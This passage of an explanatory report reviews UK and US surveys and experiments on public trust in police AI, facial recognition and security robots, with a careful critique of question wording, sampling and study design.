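Differences in who the pollsters surveyed could also explain some of the gap. But Public First found the same swing within a single group of respondents, whose support rose from 33% to at least 60% when it described a specific use. Predicting which individuals will offend, supporting judges' decisions and replacing staff were exceptions, and none had majority support.

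Older surveys had the same problem. In 2019, almost two in three Britons disagreed with police using AI such as facial recognition to identify suspects, according to The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019). That year, 49% of the 4,109 people surveyed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* supported facial recognition in day-to-day policing, "assuming appropriate safeguards are in place". A person could agree with that statement while believing the safeguards don't exist.

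Survey descriptions of police AI can presuppose that it works, as well as that safeguards are in place. The questionnaire for the Home Office survey, *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, describes each tool before the section on attitudes. It describes live facial recognition as comparing faces with police images "to quickly locate wanted criminals". None of CENTRIC's 32 scenarios describes the AI making a mistake. Respondents who rely on these descriptions are therefore judging the AI as if it works.

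Opponents' answers also change with the wording. The Home Office survey included 306 people who said that using live facial recognition to find suspects is never acceptable. When a later question listed offences, 54% of this group accepted it for murder, and only 30% still rejected it for every offence. Many of them probably said "never" to express strong dislike, and the list made them think about the disadvantages of a ban.

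### Opinions about an unfamiliar technology

Only a quarter of people in the Home Office survey had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about facial recognition in policing, and 11% had never heard of it. In Ritchie and Gray's survey, only about 10% felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when police use the technology.

People may rate a system they know little about if a survey asks them to. A third of the Home Office's respondents had never heard of officers checking identities with a phone camera, yet only 5% were unsure whether it was acceptable. Many must have formed their opinion just before answering, from the description on the screen. Such opinions may be sensible, but one news story about a wrongful stop could easily change them.

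King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* reports a June 2025 survey of more than 2,000 adults, which the university's Policy Institute ran with the civil liberties group Liberty. The survey found significant gaps in people's awareness of how little the technology is regulated. The researchers also asked what might make supporters reconsider or opponents become more accepting, which is a better test of how firm an opinion is than another question about support.

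People don't necessarily become more supportive of a technology as it becomes more familiar. Londoners' support for using live facial recognition against violent criminals fell by seven percentage points to 77% over the year to mid-2026, according to the London Datastore. The Metropolitan Police had been expanding its use of the technology. Residents may have reacted to that expansion or to reports of errors and of children on watchlists, but the trend alone doesn't show which.

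### Sponsors and samples

Almost everyone who pays for these surveys has an interest in the result. The Home Office wants more facial recognition and was preparing to consult on a new law for it. It helped write its survey questionnaire after consulting police bodies and an independent ethics group. Liberty acted for Ed Bridges, who won a legal challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) argues for banning live use except in serious cases with independent approval. CENTRIC used public research funding, but its work includes helping police forces adopt AI responsibly.

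A sponsor with an interest in the result can still commission a sound survey, but the problem is often in the summary. Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026) reports a poll in which more than four in ten people said that police should use facial recognition only once laws regulate it. Liberty calls for a halt to the rollout until there are safeguards, and says "we now know the public also wants" this. However, "more than four in ten" does not normally mean a majority. The announcement also does not name the polling company or give the sample size.

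Face Int, a facial verification company that describes itself as "privacy-first", sponsored the Opinium polls. It benefits if people want facial recognition but worry about how others do it, which is what the polls found. In London, 70% supported some police use, while two-thirds worried that errors could lead to arrests of innocent people. The headline of Jaffer's article mentioned only the concerns. GB News reported a national Opinium poll of 2,000 adults for the same company under the headline *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, although 54% agreed that people who have committed no crime should not worry about police use of the technology.

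Sampling also affects the figures. CENTRIC recruited through a commercial online panel, whose members have chosen to take surveys, and its published method mentions no weighting. About 13% of its respondents were 65 or over, while the Home Office weighted its own sample so that this age group made up 21%. Older people tend to be more favourable to police technology, so having fewer of them may have lowered CENTRIC's support figure. People who avoid online surveys may be warier of AI, in which case their absence would have raised it. A sample of 10,000 makes the random error very small but does not correct either problem.

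These surveys also covered only people in the UK and were mostly about facial recognition, so they are weak evidence of what American parents think of gun-detection cameras.

### What people say they would do

In the Home Office survey, 67% said knowing live facial recognition was in use would not affect whether they entered a public area. Another 17% said they would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, 4% would avoid it completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid it or consider doing so.

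Liberty cites a 2019 finding by the London Policing Ethics Panel that 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where they knew police were using live facial recognition. People are often poor at predicting their own behaviour, however, and someone who says the cameras wouldn't bother him may still decide not to attend a protest. Comparing attendance at similar events with and without cameras would test these predictions better than more surveys would.

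The comfort people report in surveys is an even weaker guide to how they would behave after an error. Most respondents have probably never been falsely matched, and answering a survey puts them at no risk of it.

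## Survey experiments that vary how much the machine decides

In survey experiments, researchers change part of a description of a machine and keep the rest the same. People are slightly less willing to support the machine when told that it will decide alone. Telling them that it rarely makes mistakes, or that an agency they like will run it, often changes their opinion more.

### Vignettes and conjoint designs

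A survey such as CENTRIC's can't easily separate the effect of autonomy from a system's other features, but random assignment can.

In a *vignette experiment*, researchers write several versions of a short story and randomly assign one to each participant. Half the participants might read that software spots a gun and a guard decides whether to call the police, while the other half read that the software calls the police itself. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should have about the same mix of ages, politics and experiences with the police. If one group approves less, and the difference is too large to be luck, the change in the story must have caused it.

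A *conjoint experiment* varies several features at once. A computer builds each scenario by picking a value for every feature at random, and each participant rates several scenarios. Researchers then calculate the *average marginal component effect* of each value, which for full autonomy would be

effect = average rating of scenarios with full autonomy − average rating of scenarios with human control.

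The computer picks each feature independently, so both sets of scenarios contain about the same mix of the other features. But the result is an average over that mix, so it would not show whether people hated autonomous drones and didn't mind autonomous cars.

### Five technologies and three degrees of control

Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, used a conjoint design to compare policing with other uses of AI. They questioned 1,008 American adults in October 2022, using quotas to match the population by age, gender, race and location. Their scenarios had four features:

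| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Domain | Cars, armed drones, general surgery, social media content moderation, police surveillance |
| Autonomy | Human control with no machine involvement; control that switches between human and machine; full autonomy with no human in the loop |
| Precision | Correct 85%, 90% or 99% of the time |
| Regulator | Government agencies, private industry, individual or community users |

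These values make 135 possible scenarios. After each scenario, participants used a five-point scale to say whether they supported using AI in that setting and whether they trusted it. According to the article, each person rated four scenarios, but its 5,040 ratings work out to five per person.

Compared with human control, full autonomy lowered support by 0.13 points and trust by 0.12. Support was 0.39 points higher in scenarios with 99% precision than in those with 85%, a difference about three times the effect of autonomy. The choice of regulator made no detectable difference. Police surveillance drew the most support of the five domains, 0.16 points more than cars, and the other three did not differ detectably from cars.

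Kreps and colleagues found that people preferred shared control to full autonomy by about 0.16 points. Their discussion says that people also prefer shared control to full human control, but the results don't support this, since the difference was 0.02 points with a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. Respondents seem to have objected to removing the human but not to adding the machine.

The human-control scenarios are also hard to interpret because they involved no AI, yet participants still had to say whether they supported using AI in that setting. Someone who wanted police officers to do the work themselves could reasonably have agreed or disagreed. The comparison between shared control and full autonomy avoids this problem, so it is better evidence about human oversight.

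Accuracy can outweigh autonomy when the estimated effects are added up. Fully autonomous police surveillance that is correct 99% of the time would score about 3.7 out of 5 for support, compared with about 3.4 for surveillance under shared control that is correct 85% of the time. This calculation assumes that the effects add together. It also assumes that autonomy matters as much in policing as in the other four domains, because Kreps and colleagues report its effect only as an average across all five.

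All of these effects are small compared with the differences between people. The four features together explain only about 2% of the variation in support. Age matters about as much as autonomy, and support is 0.16 points lower for each additional twenty years of age. Older people were more favourable in the British surveys, but those surveys asked only about policing, while the American age effect also covers cars, drones, surgery and social media.

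### What "90% correct" told respondents

The experiment's description of precision confuses two statistics. Its description of the middle value equates 10% false positives with being right 90% of the time. Engineers normally use "false positive rate" for the share of innocent people a system flags, which does not by itself determine precision. In the earlier example of 100,000 passers-by and 10 wanted people, a system that flagged 10% of the innocent would raise about 10,000 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in a thousand would be correct.

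Participants probably imagined that nine out of ten people the police approach would be the right ones, which is much better than a real system with a 10% false positive rate would achieve. Their answers therefore can't show how much support such a system would get. The top value is also confusing, because it described a model that is correct 99% of the time as having "up to no false positives". If such a model never raises a false alert, all of its mistakes must be misses, so people who preferred it may have been reacting to the kind of error as well as the number. The experiment does show that a promise of few mistakes is persuasive, and police forces and suppliers make such promises, often with the same ambiguity.

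### The "trust paradox"

Participants supported police surveillance more than they trusted it. The gap was 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. Kreps and colleagues use the term *trust paradox* for people's willingness to support AI that they do not trust.

The gap was largest for police surveillance, but it was nearly as large in every other area, and the smallest, for content moderation, was 0.045. It also hardly changed with autonomy, at 0.049 for full autonomy, 0.051 for shared control and 0.052 for human control. Because the gap appears even in scenarios with no machine, it may come partly from the questions themselves. People may find it easier to agree that somebody should use a tool than to say that they trust it. The average gap also doesn't measure how many people support a system they distrust.

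Kreps and colleagues proposed five explanations for the paradox:

- People fear missing out on something that others are using.
- They think the benefits outweigh the risks.
- They see no equally efficient alternative.
- They expect later versions to be safer.
- They support AI when its users are open about how it works.

A second experiment tested these explanations for armed drones, driverless cars and content moderation, but not for police surveillance, where the gap was largest. The analysis concentrated on content moderation that replaces human judgement, the least popular combination. Participants who read about it were less likely to hold the first four beliefs, and this statistically accounted for part of their low support. Openness had no detectable role. These results help explain why people dislike automated moderation, but not why they support police cameras they don't fully trust.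 Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not study the paradox directly.

In that experiment, people supported content moderation about 9% more when AI enhanced human judgement than when AI replaced it. Armed drones were an exception to this preference for human involvement, as people viewed them more favourably when AI replaced human judgement. Kreps and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how drones work, or may accept autonomous drones more readily than scholars assume.

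### An officer's judgement or an algorithm's

Hobson and colleagues recruited 642 UK residents online in November 2020 and described particular police decisions to them, rather than using a vague phrase like "police surveillance". Each participant read one of eight versions. In four, a sergeant who sees some suspicious men decides whether to stop and search them. In the other four, an inspector decides whether to send extra officers to a crime hotspot, which leaves fewer for other areas.

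The officer always chose to act, relying either on personal knowledge and experience or on a new algorithm. A successful search found items that someone could use to commit a crime, and a failed one found nothing. Crime at the hotspot fell by 16% if the action succeeded and didn't change if it failed.

Participants then rated how competent, effective and appropriate the decision was. Hobson and colleagues combined these ratings into a trust score, on which zero is roughly the average for all participants.

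| Decision and result | Officer's own judgement | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and search, succeeded | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Stop and search, failed | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Hotspot, succeeded | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| Hotspot, failed | −0.04 | −0.64 |

The algorithm made practically no difference to trust for the stop and search, but for the hotspot it lowered trust by 0.60, a large effect. Participants gave a slightly higher score to an inspector whose own judgement had failed than to one whose algorithm had succeeded, although the difference could be due to chance.

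Across all versions, Hobson and colleagues found no detectable difference in perceived fairness when an algorithm made the decision (p = 0.24, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time). Participants thought the algorithm less fair for the hotspot and, if anything, slightly fairer for the stop and search. These results are less clear than the claim in the article's abstract that people see a decision as less fair when an algorithm makes it.

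Hobson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. The British public has heard a great deal about racial bias in stop and search, so an algorithm may look like an improvement on the officer, and people may want a human to make decisions that affect a whole neighbourhood. The experiment took place a few months after an algorithm downgraded almost 40% of A-level results in England and the government had to withdraw the grades. That may have hurt the reputation of algorithms, though it would not explain why only the hotspot decision was affected.

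Failure lowered trust in the algorithm and trust in the officer by about half a point each. Procedural justice theory had predicted a larger drop for the algorithm. Only about 80 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

A human officer took the action even in the "algorithm" versions, and the questions were about that officer's decision. The experiment therefore compared an officer who uses their own judgement with one who defers to software, and never described a machine acting alone. In the hotspot story, respondents gave the inspector little credit for being involved if the algorithm supplied all the judgement.

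### Learning from one success

After reading the story, everyone answered questions about police use of algorithms in general. People who had read about an algorithm that succeeded were the most supportive, with an average score of 0.22. Those who had read about one that failed scored −0.03, and those who had read about an officer's own judgement scored −0.09. One success story therefore went with a rise of about 0.3 standard deviations over the stories without an algorithm. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is usually considered small, and 0.8 large.)

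Hobson and colleagues argue that success made people trust the decision, which in turn made them trust the technology. Their results are consistent with this, but they assigned only the story at random, not the trust, so success may have raised trust in the technology in some other way. The evidence that success mattered more for the algorithm than for the officer fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

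If the effect is real, a police force could raise support by publicising its successes without improving the system. A press release about an arrest resembles the vignette describing a success, and it rarely includes the people wrongly stopped in the process.

### Which agency uses the system

*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, a larger American experiment by Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, varied the institution and kept autonomy constant. The researchers surveyed 4,198 people between November 2021 and January 2022. Each person read about either the local sheriff's office or the FBI considering a new AI tool. The tool would either predict where crime was likely or review cases for signs of misconduct by officers. In half the versions, the agency also admitted that it lacked the money and expertise to use the tool fully.

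People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share personal data to improve it. Outright support differed by only 0.07 points, which could be chance. Politics accounted for much of the difference in trust. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. Most American sheriffs who identify with a party are Republicans, so people may have preferred the sheriff partly for political reasons and not only because the office is local.

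The other two changes had no detectable average effect. People were no more supportive of monitoring officers than of monitoring the public, and no less supportive when an agency admitted it wasn't ready to use the tool. The second result should worry anyone who expects public opinion to stop an agency from buying a system it can't manage. Readiness includes having enough trained people to check the output, and respondents seem to have taken that for granted or not thought about it.

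Average support in this experiment was below the midpoint for both agencies, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI. Kreps and colleagues found much more support for police surveillance less than a year later. The two studies differed in their tools, samples and descriptions of the tools. Schiff and colleagues told every participant that some researchers and non-profit organisations thought such systems might make errors and invade privacy without reducing crime. The earlier survey results suggest that such a warning could account for much of the difference in support.

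In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) asked whether AI changes trust in the police. They collected 18,758 responses to one-question surveys between July 2020 and April 2021. Some people rated how much they trusted those in charge of American police precincts to do what is best for society. Others rated those in charge of precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems".

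Average trust in the police fell from 4.53 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale, from above the midpoint to below it. Trust fell by 0.42 points for companies and 0.36 for hospitals. It rose by 0.20 for government agencies, which began with the least trust.

Some of the drop in trust in police who use AI may have little to do with machines making decisions. Trust also fell by 0.51 points when the question mentioned precincts that use implicit bias training, a course for staff. Respondents may have disliked any new and controversial practice, or guessed what sort of police chief would adopt it. The question also did not define AI or specify whether a human would check it. Trust varied less across the four institutions when the question mentioned AI, as would happen if people partly replaced their opinion of the institution with their opinion of AI.

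### Delegation and the feeling of control

People can trust a system more and still feel they have lost control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* with about 1,200 people in the UK. Each read three vignettes, on tax administration, welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions, which is the closest of the three to policing.

Some vignettes described how people do the work now, and others described AI doing it with benefits such as greater efficiency. The rest described the benefits but also warned that the state might come to depend on AI and lose its human expertise, that people might be unable to contest the decisions fully, or that nobody might be able to see how the system reached them.

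When people read only about the benefits, AI raised their trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised their sense that they were losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. Reading any one of the warnings raised that sense to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level in the human version. About two-thirds of the people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

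The gain in trust may reflect the promise of a better service rather than AI itself, because the AI version advertised benefits while the human version only described current practice. The loss of control is harder to explain this way, since it appeared despite the advertised benefits. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because a government can win approval for early gains and lose it once people notice what they have given up.

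The warning about contesting decisions is probably the most relevant to policing. It raised the sense of lost control more than three times as much as describing AI with benefits alone. A human reviewer may therefore reassure people mainly because they can reverse a decision. A reviewer who approves every alert would not provide that reassurance, although none of the vignettes tested this.

### How much the human share matters

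The table gives the main effects in standard deviations so that experiments with different scales are roughly comparable. The figures for Kreps and Hobson were calculated from their published averages and variation. The other researchers reported their effects in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps and colleagues | From human control to full autonomy | Support down 0.11 |
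| Kreps and colleagues | From 85% to 99% correct | Support up 0.34 |
| Hobson and colleagues | From officer's judgement to algorithm, stop and search | Trust down 0.03 |
| Hobson and colleagues | From officer's judgement to algorithm, hotspot | Trust down 0.8 |
| Hobson and colleagues | From failure to success | Trust up 0.6 |
| Schiff and colleagues | From FBI to local sheriff | Trust up 0.24 |
| Wuttke and colleagues | From human officials to AI with benefits | Trust up 0.36, sense of lost control up 0.25 |

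The penalty for removing human judgement ranges from almost nothing to a large effect, partly because the experiments worded autonomy differently. Participants in the conjoint experiment saw it as one short phrase among four, which may not have meant much to all of them, while those in the hotspot experiment read a whole story about it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), an experiment on a fictional smart assistant, the group told that the assistant lacked autonomy read seven statements about its limits, such as that it could never turn itself on. Participants then rated how autonomous it seemed, which shows whether the description had the intended effect.

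The type of decision also matters. People in the hotspot experiment wanted human judgement in a decision about a neighbourhood, but not in a street search, where many may distrust that judgement. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61% supported autonomous weapons that protected US soldiers and outperformed the alternatives, but only 41% supported them for attack with no such advantage. The review also cites a finding that human oversight may matter less for public acceptance of military AI than researchers had assumed.

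Nobody seems to have directly repeated the police experiments with the AI systems of 2026. The nearest follow-up, *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; final conference version September 2026), is about traffic cameras. It analysed answers from 601 people in China, Europe and the United States. Each person rated cameras that human operators watch, cameras whose footage AI analyses for officers to act on, and AI cameras that also display offenders' names and faces on roadside screens.

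People in all three regions liked the human-watched cameras most and the public shaming least. Chinese respondents accepted both AI versions more readily than respondents in the other two regions did. Region affected how capable people thought the system was as much as the type of camera did. But Wang and colleagues could not assign people to regions at random and recruited partly through participants' contacts, so the regional differences may reflect who answered the survey.

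People who have time to discuss police AI seem to set the same limit on it as the conjoint respondents. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a workshop on 13 uses. Participants gave only three of them an average risk above medium. They accepted tools that inform human judgement and resisted those that might displace it, even though they talked at length about human bias.

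Together, the experiments suggest that keeping a person involved usually raises approval a little, and that the benefit depends on people believing that this person exercises judgement. A force that wants public support would often gain more by credibly claiming that its system is accurate. Making that claim also costs less than paying reviewers, so it is tempting to rely on the claim instead.

### Hypothetical cases and real ones

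Participants in these experiments judged imaginary events that would not affect them. In the failed stop and search, they read about officers searching men who had nothing on them. Someone searched in real life might care far more than they did about whether a person had thought about the decision, or might care only that the police were wrong. Schiff and colleagues asked people whether they would pay higher taxes for the tool, but nobody had to pay.

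The vignettes also simplify oversight. When Kreps and colleagues described shared control, they gave the model's accuracy but not the human's ability to catch its mistakes. Participants had to guess how useful the human would be, so their preference for shared control partly reflects a belief about human reviewers that may be wrong.

Most of the evidence is also American or British. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 earlier studies and found that 23 were conducted only in the United States. The experiments on policing all took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and people who now use AI every day may have become more comfortable with it or more familiar with its mistakes.

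## Experiments with security robots and emergency guides

Some experimenters have shown people a video of a robot using force and asked them to rate it. These ratings show that people are wary of a security robot that has more freedom to act. Other experimenters have put people in a smoky corridor or at a locked door with a real robot. Many of these people followed or helped the robot even though they had good reason to doubt it.

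### Judging a robot that uses force

In *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019), 200 online participants watched a two-minute video of a robot guarding a checkpoint. The robot checks two men's badges and lets them through, but refuses a third, who looks confused and approaches it. It gives him a final warning. When he comes closer to scan his badge again, it turns a high-intensity strobe light on him, and he covers his eyes and backs away. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did. Patrol robots in service, such as Knightscope's K5, don't have the power to turn a strobe light on people like this.

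*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) used a similar video to test what changes these judgements. Its 320 participants each saw one of eight versions, which combined two levels of reliability with four statements about the robot's social intent. Reliability affected both people's trust in the robot and their beliefs about how trustworthy it was. In the reported results, stated intent affected only the beliefs. A supplier that describes its guard robot as programmed to protect people may therefore make the robot seem more trustworthy without increasing people's trust in it. But only about 40 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of stated intent on trust.

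*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024), a follow-up with 340 people, varied how much authority the robot had to make decisions and whether its intent was benevolent or self-protective. People trusted the benevolent robot more. Intent may have mattered more here than in the earlier experiment because a guard robot that puts its own safety first is unappealing.

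The effects of authority and intent also depended on each other, and intent seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to act on it. This makes sense because a visitor has more reason to care what a robot is trying to achieve when it can choose its response. If it must use its strobe on anyone who fails a badge check, knowing its stated intent does little to help the visitor predict what will happen.

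Participants in both experiments were more willing to see such robots used in military settings than in public ones. Support for an armed robot at an air base gate is therefore poor evidence that people would support one in a shopping centre.

In *Autonomy Acceptance Model (AAM)*, Ye, Jo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 236 people to watch a video introducing a security robot with low, moderate or high autonomy that posed either a low or a high physical risk to humans. More autonomy tended to lower acceptance, by an amount that depended on the physical risk. This fits CENTRIC's British survey, in which people trusted a machine far more to order police uniforms than to dispatch officers.

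Ye and colleagues built on the *technology acceptance model*, a theory that people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Both beliefs were associated with higher acceptance of the robot, as was trust. But the researchers assigned only autonomy and risk at random, so the experiment is better evidence that autonomy lowers acceptance than that trust raises it.

### Fairness and a robot's authority

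More recent studies have examined how a security robot uses its power. *Rewarding Trust* (2025) looked at whether people accept and trust a robot more if it can offer rewards. *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) dealt with interactional fairness (how the robot treats people) and distributive fairness (how it shares out benefits and burdens). The paper describes fairness as central to how people respond to human authority, as procedural justice theory does.

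Some evidence suggests that fairness matters for robots too. In SKEMA's interview *Pr. Valentina Pitardi*, the Surrey Business School marketing researcher says she found that people generally comply less with instructions from a robot than with the same kind of instructions from a human. She attributes this largely to people feeling that the robot treats them less fairly.

*Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier experiments that also suggest robots have limited authority over people. In one, only half the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions. In another, people cheated slightly more and felt less guilty about it when the authority figure present was a robot rather than a human. Politeness seems to help, since people found polite guard robots fairer and less intimidating than rude ones.

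In the best-known experiment on the subject, people were not quick to ignore a robot that had just made an obvious mistake, which is surprising if robots have so little authority.

### Following a robot out of a fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire without telling participants what the experiment was about. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the participants, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which led some participants to the wrong room first and circled it twice.

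The experimenters then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red. Its arms pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

The researchers analysed results from 26 people, all of whom followed the robot, although half had watched it fail minutes earlier. Published accounts give several other totals. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology blog, reports that 30 people took part, but two left the study for unrelated reasons and two stayed in the room. If the two who stayed are counted as not following the robot, the result is 26 out of 28, or 93%.

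Georgia Tech's figure of 42 volunteers also includes smaller follow-up trials. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 left by the marked exit, so those three must have been in the follow-ups. In some of these trials, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that people chose not to follow the robot only when it made an error during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

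Only 13 people in the main experiment had just seen the robot get lost. Even if all 13 followed it, the true rate of following among similar people could plausibly be as low as 75%, which would still be remarkably high.

But following the robot was arguably reasonable, since smoke filled the way participants had come in and the robot was pointing to a real exit. They might also have thought that a robot bad at finding conference rooms could still locate the fire. Heading for the blocked room is better evidence of overtrust, but few people faced that choice.

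The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. They also considered that participants may not have felt in real danger, or may have followed the robot to be polite or to complete the experiment. Several participants said they followed it because of its illuminated sign. Repeating the experiment with a human guide, or just a lit arrow, would help separate trust in robots from obedience to anything that looks official.

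People had behaved very differently in the team's earlier simulations. About 70% of participants chose to follow a guide robot in an emergency, but most of those it had already guided badly refused to use it again and said they no longer trusted it, as research on algorithm aversion would predict. In the real corridor, people had to choose quickly, and following the robot was the most visible way out. An officer with a live alert on his phone is in a similar position, so what he says about the system in a calm interview may not predict whether he acts on the alert.

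### A robot at a locked door

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested people who, unlike the participants in the fire experiment, didn't know they were in a study. They placed a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which asked people to let it through as they approached. Signs at the doors warned residents not to let others follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

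The study covered 72 encounters with 108 people. In some, the robot carried a box of biscuits, bore the branding of a fictional company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery.

| What the robot asked | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asked to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asked to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| "Delivery" robot asked to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

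Disguising the robot as a biscuit delivery robot raised the share of individuals who helped it enter from 19% to 76%, although carrying biscuits was no evidence that it was allowed in. People who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for. Almost everyone who met the disguised robot thought it was delivering biscuits, and none of them gave uncertainty about its purpose as a reason for helping or refusing. As with the illuminated sign in the fire, people seem to have judged the robot mostly by its apparent role.

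Groups helped the robot whether or not it wore the disguise. One group asked the undisguised robot if it had a swipe card, got no answer, and let it in anyway. Booth and colleagues think group members may have kept their doubts to themselves or felt reassured by one another's presence.

People helped the robot in 13 of the 15 encounters (87%) in which someone mentioned that it might be carrying a bomb, compared with 51% of the encounters in which nobody did. Booth and colleagues call this only a trend, because the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The interview questions may also have produced some of the difference. Researchers asked helpers what concerns or hesitations they had, but asked those who refused why they hadn't let the robot in. This gave helpers more of an invitation to list their worries, and some may not have thought of a bomb until then. The result doesn't show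 that fear makes people more helpful, but any helpers who did think of a bomb at the door helped anyway.

People also hold doors open for human strangers. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report on undercover agents who tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas in 1999 and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory experiment shows that an intruder might get a robot past a locked door with a cheap costume, but it had no human stranger for comparison, so it can't show that people trust robots more than each other.

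Participants who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to have helped, with a correlation of 0.38. But they rated their trust after the encounter, so their decision whether to help may have influenced the rating. Men reported more trust than women, at 3.5 against 2.7 on a five-point scale, but gender had no detectable effect on helping. In the guard-robot video, women had reported more trust than men, so neither result supports a general claim about gender.

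### When the robot agrees with what people see

People often have their own view of a situation before a robot reports on it. In a computer simulation, 118 psychology students played a soldier checking a convoy's route for threats. At each of 24 stops, they looked at a street scene for about 20 seconds and then read a robot's report that the area was safe or threatening. The scenes varied in visible signs of danger, such as angry people, abandoned bags and broken windows. Participants never learned whether the robot was right.

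Participants trusted the robot most when its verdict matched what they could see. The researchers concluded that they behaved like Bayesian decision-makers, who combine new evidence with what they already believe.

This can be sensible. Suppose a robot warns about 80% of real threats and 20% of harmless scenes. On a calm street where the chance of a threat is 10%, a warning raises it to about 31%. On a street where the chance is already 60%, the same warning raises it to about 86%, so people are right to believe the second warning more readily.

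A robot is most useful when it detects something people can't see, but people trust those warnings least. The visible cues can also mislead. The dangerous scenes in the simulation had run-down buildings as well as angry crowds, and a police officer who treats boarded-up windows as evidence of a threat will believe false alerts more readily in poor neighbourhoods. Software trained on past police records may make the same mistake, and the officer's agreement with it would then not be an independent check.

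The robot told half the participants that it relied on physical evidence, such as chemical traces or the shape of a weapon, and the other half that it inferred people's emotions and intentions. Several measures of participants' attitudes to robots predicted trust better in the second group. People may therefore disagree more about whether to trust a camera said to detect aggression than a sensor that detects explosives.

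### The timing and meaning of mistakes

Two systems with the same accuracy can earn different levels of trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people work with image-recognition software. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media, and each saw 14 images. For most participants, the software wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The error was either severe or minor, as a separate group had judged beforehand.

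Trust depended on how severe the mistake was and when it happened. The order of results could influence people, especially in contexts they saw as low-risk. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by arranging results so that the sequence ends well. For example, a supplier demonstrating a gun-detection camera to a school board could show a false alarm early and finish with several correct detections.

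These results come from image software, and each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people. Previous experiments with robots had conflicting results about timing. In one that Freel and colleagues cite, failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, while in another, severe errors at the beginning were the most damaging. One false alert in 14 images is also a much milder first experience of a system than an officer would have with a watchlist camera whose alerts are mostly false.

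People's trust after a mistake also depends on why they think it happened. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants had a human or robot partner who led them into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting to an error restored people's belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while admitting to a choice restored only their belief in its ability. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no difference.

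This suggests a drawback of self-direction that accuracy figures don't measure. People can blame a sensor when a robot on a fixed route misses an intruder. But if the robot decides to leave a door unguarded because it predicts trouble elsewhere, they may object to its priorities even after an engineer has fixed the problem.

A robot's movement may have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) describes a brain study in which people processed a mistake by an animated robot more like a person's mistake, while the same mistake by a motionless robot seemed mechanical. But the participants were all young men, and the researchers used only one robot design.

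### Does autonomy raise trust or lower it?

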